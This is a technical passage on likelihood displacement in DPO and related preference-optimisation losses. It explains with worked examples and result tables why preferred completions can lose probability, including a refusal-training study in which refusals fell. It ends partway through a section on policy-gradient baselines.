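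| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
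| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The falls in the preferred token's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest is harmless because the tokens that gained notable probability were the same word in lower case or with a leading space. The fall does damage when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The same patterns appeared with IPO and in models that had skipped the supervised stage. Earlier work had attributed the fall to that stage, to limited model capacity, or to the presence of many examples or many tokens. These experiments show that it can happen without several examples, long answers or a supervised stage.

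The preferred completion can become less likely because of how a model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token has its own vector, the unembedding $W$, and its logit is the dot product $W \cdot h$. When the two completions are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. This changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

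Suppose the first coordinate of an unembedding measures agreement, so that "Yes" is $(1, 0)$, "No" is $(-1, 0)$ and the more emphatic "Never" is $(-2, 1)$. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ along $(1, -1)$. With a step of 0.5:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never (dispreferred) | −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
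| Yes | +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

An update in the direction from "Never" to "No" also moves the model towards agreement, and so towards "Yes". The model is now 16 times as likely to answer "No" as "Never", up from 6 times, which lowers the loss, but it answers "Yes" most of the time.

This example keeps the unembeddings fixed. Training them as well adds an effect that raises the probability of "No", as in the free-logit model, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Yuan and colleagues' proof for single tokens assumes a frozen hidden embedding and a trainable last layer, which is why its result differs from this example. In a full network, the probability of a preferred single-token answer can rise or fall, depending on the geometry of the tokens.

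### A score for risky pairs

For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the hidden embeddings. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred completion and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for the preferred completion to become less likely, $g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_w\rVert^2 > 0$, but with summed embeddings in place of gradients. If the sums were $(1, 0)$ for the preferred completion and $(1.5, 1)$ for the other, the score would be 0.5. The score is an approximation because its derivation treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change directly, and replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with ones. Computing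 it takes a single pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each set separately. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of the preferred completions fell. The highest-scoring sets produced severe displacement, while preferred completions in the lowest-scoring sets gained probability. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

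Two simpler measures, the similarity of the last hidden embeddings and edit distance, did not predict the falls in likelihood. Edit distance is the number of changes that turn one text into the other, and earlier work had proposed it as a warning sign. Near-identical wording did matter in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment task, but they built those pairs to differ in one word. On ordinary chat data, two texts can look quite different and still shift the network's parameters in similar directions.

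Length also affects the CHES score. Current models tend to produce hidden embeddings with positive dot products (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer dispreferred completion adds more positive terms to the score. In pairs with high scores, the dispreferred completion is often longer than the preferred one. This is consistent with DPO weighting each token in a completion equally, which gives a longer dispreferred completion a larger total push. Razin and colleagues filter with a version of CHES that divides by length.

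### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same researchers then looked for damage in a realistic task. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

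DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No competing goal explains the drop, because nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness.

Since the models were already fairly cautious, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Such a pair resembles "No" against "Never". The update makes one refusal less likely in favour of another and shifts probability towards compliance. The refusal rate dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of harmful non-refusals.

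Two changes to training each stopped the refusal rate from dropping. One added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred completion's probability. The other used plain DPO but trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and it raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the rate fell again when more were kept, so filtering's advantage required discarding at least 85% of the data.

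Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the filter tended to keep these contrasting pairs. A developer might get much of the same benefit by using the judge's existing labels to drop tied pairs. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps with general instruction-following data.

### The squeezing effect

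When both completions lose probability, other completions must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this shift to the negative half of the update. Penalising a token with weight $a$ lowers its logit by $a(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, and raises every other token's logit by $a$ times that token's probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase.

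The effect is strongest when the penalised token is already unlikely. The table shows one step with $a = 1$ on a distribution over four tokens, first with a penalty on the rarest token and then on the most common one.

| Token | Before | After a penalty on D | After a penalty on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.885 |
| B | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

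Penalising D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by almost six. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not penalised. If B is the next token of the preferred completion, that completion becomes less likely. Penalising A instead spreads the lost probability over all the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland call the pattern produced by penalising D the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, the most likely token other than the penalised one always gains probability.

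They then followed it in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons of chat answers. During DPO, probability fell for the preferred and dispreferred completions, rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts and random sentences. To find where that probability went, they took the model's most likely token at every position of the preferred text and summed the log-probabilities of those tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred completion by less, from −130 to −90.

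The most likely token isn't necessarily a good one, because it reflects what the model already tended to write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper distribution may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) draws the same connection.

A preferred token can offset the squeeze at the point where the two completions first differ. The preceding text is identical there, so the positive half of the update cancels the side effects of the negative half, as it did in the free-logit model. After that point, the contexts differ and the cancellation is incomplete, which means squeezing occurs mainly in the later parts of a pair. It cannot explain the "No" and "Never" experiments, where both tokens follow the same prompt, so displacement has at least two separate causes.

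Off-policy data make squeezing worse because completions from another model often contain tokens that are unlikely under the policy. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B by making the dispreferred completions more likely before DPO. They ran supervised fine-tuning on both completions of each pair instead of only the preferred one, then applied DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The direction of this effect supports the explanation. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because after two passes the model won only 52% according to Claude 3 Haiku.

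On-policy data don't reliably prevent displacement either. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the same models that Razin and colleagues then trained, and displacement was still severe.

### Is the fall to be expected?

Some of the fall follows from the mathematics of moving away from a reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, consider the average implicit reward of completions sampled from the reference model:

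$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. So training lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's completions, whatever the policy learns. Suppose the reference model splits its probability equally between two completions and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. Their log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51, even though one completion has become almost twice as likely.

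The favoured completion can become more likely in that example because the argument concerns only an average over everything the reference model writes. It applies to the preferred completions only if they are typical samples from that model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that they often roughly are, because developers commonly create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred completions alone. On TL;DR summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, implicit rewards fell for both completions when DPO followed such fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the implicit rewards of the preferred completions stayed above zero.

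*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) says the argument shows that DPO inevitably lowers the preferred completion's likelihood. This is too strong because the argument depends on the condition on the reference model. The single-token experiments also found displacement in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, where the condition does not hold. The formula does not determine how far the likelihood falls or where the lost probability goes. Drops from 0.99 to 0.98 and from 0.99 to 0.03 both satisfy it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues themselves warn that lowering the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated completions could cause overfitting.

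A fall in the preferred completion's probability can also be the right outcome. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a full explanation with a reward of 3, a vague apology with a reward of 1 and a lie with a reward of 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the penalised objective gives them 0.73, 0.20 and 0.07. If the dataset compares only the apology with the lie, the apology is the preferred completion, but its probability should still fall by half because the full explanation has a higher reward.

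A dataset with only that pair contains no information about the better answer. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy can multiply the probabilities of all the completions in the data for a prompt by the same factor, and distribute the remaining probability in any way, without changing the DPO loss. If two models keep the same ratio between the probabilities of the apology and the lie, they have the same loss, even if one moves the lost probability to the full explanation and the other moves it to an insult. The network's existing structure determines where that probability goes, through the embeddings and the squeezing effect described above.

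### Harmless and harmful displacement

Razin and colleagues therefore classify displacement by which completions gain probability. It is benign if those completions are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. The researchers note that DPO and its relatives have improved many models' responses to general instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. An open-ended question has many good answers, so one wording can become less likely without making the model's answers worse.

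Yuan and colleagues observe that a fall in the likelihood of preferred completions is worrying when those completions are close to ideal, such as human-written solutions to mathematics problems or answers from a much stronger model. When both completions are samples from the model in training, it is less clear that either should become more likely. Yuan and colleagues also point to the opposite failure, in which both completions become more likely. This is a problem in safety training, which aims to make harmful answers rarer, because a wider margin between the two completions does not guarantee that the harmful one becomes less likely.

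The preferred completion's log-probability during training is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. It falls sharply when the model shifts from "Yes" to "yes", which means the same thing, and less when it shifts from "No" to "Yeah", which means the opposite. Sampling from the trained model and scoring the samples for the behaviour in question would distinguish these cases.

Later work has mostly refined the account of when displacement begins. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the initial probabilities of the two completions and on how similar they are. In its training curves, the preferred completion's probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the dispreferred completion's probability falls throughout. This pattern helps reconcile the rise that Kim and colleagues found after one step in their single-pair test with the falls that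 Razin and colleagues saw over longer runs on a single prompt.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that process images as well as text. It attributes this to "easy negatives", dispreferred completions to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but often not small enough to suppress the noisy push on the dispreferred completion. This is plausible because the weight declines slowly when $\beta$ is low.

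It is not settled whether displacement is less severe in newer models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still treats it as an unsolved weakness of DPO and cites eleven papers that report it. The detailed measurements by Yuan, Razin, Ren and Rafailov and their colleagues all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Making a model larger does not remove the cause, because its completions still share parameters and the loss still depends only on the margin. But a larger model's embeddings might separate similar texts better, which would weaken the coupling. The size of that effect can't be determined from these measurements.

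## Changing the balance between preferred and dispreferred completions

Giving the preferred completion more weight than the dispreferred one counteracts likelihood displacement, but too much extra weight makes both completions more likely.

Write the two update weights as $+d_w$ and $-d_l$. When the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ have a positive inner product, the conditions that Yuan and colleagues derive for a small step give a range of ratios in which the preferred completion rises and the dispreferred one falls:

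$$\frac{g_w \cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{\lVert g_l\rVert^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

In the earlier two-parameter example, with $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (1.5, 1)$, the range runs from 1.5 to about 2.17. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below this range. The table shows how the log-probabilities change as the weight on the dispreferred completion shrinks.

| Weights | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Growth of the gap |
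|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | −0.50 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| +1 / −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.94 | 0.81 |
| +1 / −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| +1 / −0.33 | +0.50 | +0.42 | 0.08 |
| +1 / 0 | +1.00 | +1.50 | −0.50 |

Each reduction benefits the preferred completion but makes the gap grow more slowly. The last row is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completion, which in this example benefits the dispreferred completion even more.

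### Adding weight to the preferred completion

The simplest change adds a supervised term to the loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Adding a supervised term with coefficient $\lambda$ on the preferred completion changes the weights to $+(\beta\sigma(-m) + \lambda)$ and $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, they start at +1.05 and −0.05, a ratio of 21. As the margin $m$ grows, $\beta\sigma(-m)$ shrinks but $\lambda$ stays fixed, so at a margin of 2.2 the ratio is about 100 and the update almost entirely trains the model to imitate the preferred completion. Averaging the supervised term over tokens makes its effect much smaller, so for a completion of 100 tokens the starting weights are +0.06 and −0.05.

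Yuan and colleagues also ran their Reddit summary experiment with three losses that contain such a term: SLiC-HF, a ranking loss called RRHF, and CPO, which resembles DPO without a reference model. The preferred summaries became steadily more likely under all three.

The drawback of the supervised term is that it makes the model imitate text more, regardless of the text's quality. It would raise the probability of the vague apology in the earlier example, even though a full explanation has a higher reward. In the safety experiment described earlier, the supervised term did stop the fall in refusals, but discarding most of the pairs worked better.

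DPOP, a method by Pal and colleagues, adds weight only when the preferred completion has become less likely than it was under the reference model. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -u_w)\big), \qquad u_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

DPOP is identical to DPO while $u_w$ is positive. Once $u_w$ is negative, the weights on the preferred and dispreferred completions are $+(\beta+\lambda)\sigma(-m')$ and $-\beta\sigma(-m')$, where $m'$ is the margin after the penalty. For example, if the preferred completion has a log-ratio of −7 and the dispreferred one −10, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives weights of ±0.043. With $\lambda = 0.5$, DPOP's penalty lowers the margin from 0.3 to −3.2, and the weights become +0.58 and −0.10. The penalty therefore increases the size of both weights, but increases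 the preferred completion's weight more.

The preferred summaries also became more likely under DPOP in the same tests. These tests used $\lambda = 50$, so the penalty dominated the loss as soon as it switched on. DPOP makes the model imitate preferred completions less than a permanent supervised term does, but it penalizes every fall in their probability below the reference model's. This includes harmless falls, such as when probability shifts from "Yes" to "yes", and justified ones, such as when it shifts to a better answer that isn't in the preference pair.

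### Taking weight off the dispreferred completion

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred completion's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\ell_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma(m_f), \qquad m_f = \hat r(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r(x,y_l)$$

The weights are $+\beta\sigma(-m_f)$ and $-f\beta\sigma(-m_f)$, so the ratio of their magnitudes is $1/f$. The second and third rows of the table above correspond to $f = 0.75$ and $f = 0.5$.

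Their theorem compares one step of this loss with one step of DPO. When the two losses have the same sigmoid factor, as they do at the start of training, this loss adds $C(1-f)\,g_w \cdot g_l$ to DPO's change in the preferred log-probability and $C(1-f)\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2)$ to its change in the gap. On UltraFeedback test pairs, with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the first term was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. A lower $f$ therefore usually helps the preferred completion and slows the growth of the gap. For pairs with opposed gradients, it reduces the preferred completion's gain.

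Training runs showed the same trade-off. Lower values of $f$ left the preferred completions more likely but reduced the share of test pairs with a positive margin. Even $f = 0.99$ visibly raised the preferred log-probabilities, with almost no change in the margins.

The effect on answer quality is less clear. To score models trained on UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which a judge model (here GPT-4o) rates answers from 1 to 10.

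| $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.65 | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

They also tried schedules that raised or lowered $f$ during training. Of all 16 settings, 7 beat DPO on Llama and 3 on Qwen. The scores move up and down between neighbouring values of $f$, so gains of 0.2 could be noise. The drop in score at $f = 0.5$ is larger and appears in both models.

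Other results favour DPO-Shift more strongly, but they partly measure how well the model imitates the dataset's answers. On the preferred completions in the UltraFeedback test set, the model trained with $f = 0.95$ had a perplexity of 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these values correspond to probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05. DPO-Shift is designed to raise this probability. In head-to-head comparisons, DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge received the dataset's answer and instructions to consider how close each response came to it.

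Raising $f$ to 1.05 instead soon made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text. This is probably because, for any $f$ above 1, the policy can keep lowering the loss by making both completions less likely. If both log-ratios fall to $-L$, the margin is $\beta(f-1)L$, which grows with $L$, and $L$ has no upper limit. With $f$ below 1, the policy can lower the loss by making both completions more likely, but probabilities cannot exceed one.

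### Matching the weights to the gradients

A fixed factor cannot suit every pair, because the workable range of ratios depends on the gradients. Yuan and colleagues propose setting the ratio for each pair by dividing each completion's gradient by its norm. Their Normalized Preference Optimization changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\frac{g_w}{\lVert g_w\rVert} - \frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert}\right]$$

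The weights are $+\beta\sigma(-m)/\lVert g_w\rVert$ for the preferred completion and $-\beta\sigma(-m)/\lVert g_l\rVert$ for the dispreferred one, so the ratio of their magnitudes is $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$. This ratio is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, so it always lies within the range. In the example it is 1.80. With the preferred weight scaled to 1, the dispreferred weight is −0.55, the preferred log-probability rises by 0.17, and the dispreferred one falls by 0.30.

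The guarantee covers only one small step on one pair, and other pairs in the batch can still undo that step's effect. The method also makes slower progress when the completions are similar, because both changes are proportional to $1 - \cos\theta_g$, where $\theta_g$ is the angle between the two gradients. This factor approaches zero as the gradients align. Computing the norms also adds computation, since ordinary training needs only the summed gradient of a batch. Yuan and colleagues propose the method but report no training results for it.

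### Scoring completions one at a time

A loss can also give each completion its own target, so that widening the gap between them is not enough to minimise the loss. SPPO, for example, pulls the preferred log-probability towards a large positive constant $K$ and the dispreferred one towards $-K$. In the simplified form that Yuan and colleagues analyse, the weights are proportional to $K - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $-(K + \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. With $K = 1000$ and log-probabilities of −100 and −120, they are proportional to 1,100 and −880. In the summary experiments, this loss raised the log-probabilities of preferred completions and lowered those of dispreferred ones.

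**KTO.** Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs no pairs at all, only a label on each completion as desired or undesired. Its name refers to the psychologists whose theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's reference point $z$ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on average. Training increases $\lambda_w\,\sigma(\hat r - z)$ for a desired completion and $\lambda_l\,\sigma(z - \hat r)$ for an undesired one. The weights are

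$$+\lambda_w\,\beta\,\sigma(\hat r - z)\,\sigma(z - \hat r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\lambda_l\,\beta\,\sigma(\hat r - z)\,\sigma(z - \hat r)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_w = \lambda_l = 1$, a completion at the reference point has a weight of magnitude 0.025. If its implicit reward is 4 above or below that point, the magnitude drops to 0.0018. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to a desired completion that the policy has made very unlikely, whereas DPO's weight approaches its maximum when the policy gets a pair badly wrong.

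The two $\lambda$ values let the developer correct for unequal numbers of labels. If a dataset has four undesired completions for every desired one, setting $\lambda_w$ to four times $\lambda_l$ gives the two groups equal total weight at the reference point. However, the developer has two more settings to tune, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that, in general, one can't predict whether each completion's probability will rise or fall without knowing them.

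**PRO.** Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that DPO already contains a separate score for each completion. For a single labelled pair, their decomposition amounts to splitting DPO's weight in two:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m) = \frac{\beta}{2} - \beta\left(\sigma(m) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The constant $\beta/2$ is the push from the label. The remaining term pulls the margin back towards zero and does not depend on which completion won. At a margin of 2.2 with $\beta = 0.1$, the push is 0.05 and the pull is 0.04, which leaves the usual weight of 0.01. When there are many comparisons, the push on a completion is proportional to $p - 1/2$, where $p$ is its average chance of beating the others.

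Because the pull needs no labels, it can also act on completions outside the pair. In ordinary DPO it acts only within the pair, so nothing stops the probabilities of both completions from falling together. PRO adds an artificial completion to the comparison, the "hyper response", which represents all unlabelled completions. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled completions, so PRO needs no new samples to calculate it.

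For pairs, one version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with added ties between each labelled completion and the hyper response. In the earlier pair, the completions have log-ratios of −7 and −10. The hyper response holds nearly all the probability under both models, so its log-ratio is close to zero. The ties add weights of +0.017 and +0.023 because both completions have fallen relative to everything else. If every comparison counts equally, the total weights are +0.059 and −0.019, instead of DPO's ±0.043.

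Guo and colleagues prove that this fixes the probability of each labelled completion at the optimum, provided the pull is strong enough. It fixes only the total probability of the unlabelled completions, so the loss still does not depend on whether a good or a bad one gains probability. The proof treats the policy as a freely adjustable distribution, so it does not rule out temporary displacement through shared parameters.

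The results come from fine-tuning a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, and those reported for each method are its best over several values of $\beta$. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7% |
| PRO, paired labels | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0% |
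| PRO, separate labels | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1% |

PRO performed no worse when the pairs were split into single completions labelled desired or undesired. However, scoring completions separately did not always prevent problems. In other runs, on Anthropic-HH with $\beta = 0.1$, the average length of a KTO-trained model's answers more than doubled and its win rate dropped, while both stayed steady for the PRO-trained model.

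When each completion has its own label, 1 for desired or 0 for undesired, PRO subtracts the average label from each one. With one desired completion and 100 undesired ones, the desired completion gets a score of +0.99 and each undesired one gets −0.0099, so the scores sum to zero. Guo and colleagues tested such an imbalance on Pythia-6.9B by discarding 99% of the desired completions in Anthropic-HH. With the values of $\beta$ that had worked best on the full data, the model trained with KTO won only 22.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, and the model trained with PRO won 5.6%. Both models produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens.

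Balancing the totals was therefore not enough to keep training stable. Increasing the coefficient on PRO's pull from 2.5 to 17.5 raised its win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it reached on the full dataset. Discarding 99% of the undesired completions instead did little harm, with win rates of 48.9% for PRO and 48.3% for KTO before any such adjustment. Training on almost entirely undesired completions therefore required a much stronger pull, and finding the right coefficient took extra tuning.

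### Weights on whole pairs

Some methods multiply the whole pair's loss by a factor $q$, so the weights become $+q\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $-q\beta\sigma(-m)$. The ratio of their sizes is still 1. For a small step on that pair alone, $q$ changes how far the two completions' probabilities move, but not whether each rises or falls.

If $q$ is the same for every pair, it acts much like a change in the learning rate. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) divides DPO's gradient by $\beta$ and notes that retuning the learning rate can offset much of the resulting difference in speed. If $q$ varies between pairs, it also changes which pairs contribute most to the batch's gradient.

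Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) sets $q$ according to the current policy's probability of the two completions. Pairs that the policy is more likely to write count for more, which makes a fixed dataset resemble on-policy data. This should reduce the squeezing that comes from penalising very unlikely text, but the policy also learns less from good answers that it would rarely write.

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, compared WPO with DPO and with two losses that score completions individually, APO-zero and NCA. They trained a model that generates speech as tokens, using human recordings as preferred completions and the model's own speech as dispreferred ones. Before this training, the model's word error rate, which measures how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong, was 3.87%.

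| Loss | Change in log-probability per token of the recordings, $\beta = 0.1$ | Word error rate, $\beta = 0.1$ | Word error rate, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.348 | 4.59% | 29.78% |
| WPO | −0.295 | 4.81% | 25.57% |
| APO-zero | +0.083 | 3.73% | 3.77% |
| NCA | +0.033 | 3.76% | 3.67% |

WPO reduced the fall in likelihood only slightly, as expected from its equal weights. The same $\beta$ produces updates of different strengths in different losses, so the last column shows sensitivity to this setting more than overall merit. The fall was not always harmful. When Vu and colleagues used synthetic speech from a stronger model as the preferred completions, DPO lowered their log-probability by 0.318 per token, but the DPO-trained model's word error rate improved to 3.27%, slightly better than APO-zero's 3.32%.

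A loss can also weight pairs using the reward gap $\Delta$, the difference between the two completions' scores from a reward model or a judge. It can multiply the pair's weight by $\Delta$, which gives $\pm\Delta\beta\sigma(-m)$, or require a margin of at least about $\Delta$, which gives $\pm\beta\sigma(\Delta - m)$. At the start of training, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives every pair a weight of magnitude 0.05. For two pairs with gaps of 2 and 0.1, multiplying by $\Delta$ changes the magnitudes to 0.1 and 0.005, while requiring a margin changes them to 0.088 and 0.052. Both methods depend on the scale of the scores, and errors in the scores carry over into the weights.

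Researchers disagree about whether large gaps deserve this emphasis. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies that favour large gaps in the training data and two that favour moderate ones. In their own experiments, they kept the preferred completions identical and widened the gap by choosing worse dispreferred ones. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 1.4 points in one test and 0.8 in another. Pairs with large gaps tend to have better preferred completions, so weighting by the gap might help mainly by emphasising good completions.

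### Do dispreferred completions deserve less weight?

Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred completions. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, ranked five completions per prompt with a reward model, and ran DPO on different combinations of them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

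| Preferred / dispreferred | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / second best | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Second worst / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Best only, supervised fine-tuning | 18.7% | 35.8% |

Improving the preferred completions added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback. Replacing the second-best completion with the worst one as the dispreferred text added 2.9.

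Their theory does not explain this asymmetry by itself. If the preferred and dispreferred completions come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Doubling a text's frequency among the dispreferred completions has the same effect as halving it among the preferred ones. Pan and colleagues argue that the dispreferred distribution can still change greatly where preferred completions are rare without affecting the result much. They also infer that DPO cannot be expected to produce answers much better than the preferred ones. This inference is most convincing at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a text twice as common among preferred completions as among dispreferred ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling, so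 the policy can do much more than copy the preferred completions.

Their argument is stronger when the dispreferred completions are fresh samples from the current policy. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over a policy's own samples is zero, so a constant negative weight on them adds nothing to the expected gradient. For small $\beta$, the remaining gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions, with a penalty for drift. In their tests, DPO with fresh dispreferred samples scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, against 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

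These experiments do not directly justify weaker weights on dispreferred completions, because they vary the quality of the text while every DPO run keeps the weights equal and opposite. A model may learn equally well from several different bad answers and still need a large negative weight on whichever one it sees. The supervised runs come closer to testing this because they remove the negative weight. On UltraFeedback, the supervised model scored less than a point lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the model trained on the best/worst pairs, but 5.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 3.3 points lower on IFEval. DPO-Shift's poor scores at $f = 0.5$ also count against a large reduction in the negative weight.

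Where the dispreferred completions came from also mattered more than how they ranked in quality. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, using the model's own samples as dispreferred completions, the UltraFeedback win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. The same change added only 1.9 points when the preferred completions were poor.

Reducing the weight on dispreferred completions slightly is easiest to justify when the preferred completions come from a much stronger model and are worth imitating. In safety training, this reduction is a drawback because it directly weakens the push away from harmful completions.

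## Giving each completion its own advantage

Policy-gradient methods sample completions from the policy and weight each one by its advantage, without needing preference pairs. RLOO, GRPO and PPO differ in where the baseline comes from and whether they rescale the advantage.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the aim is to raise the average reward of the policy's completions, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

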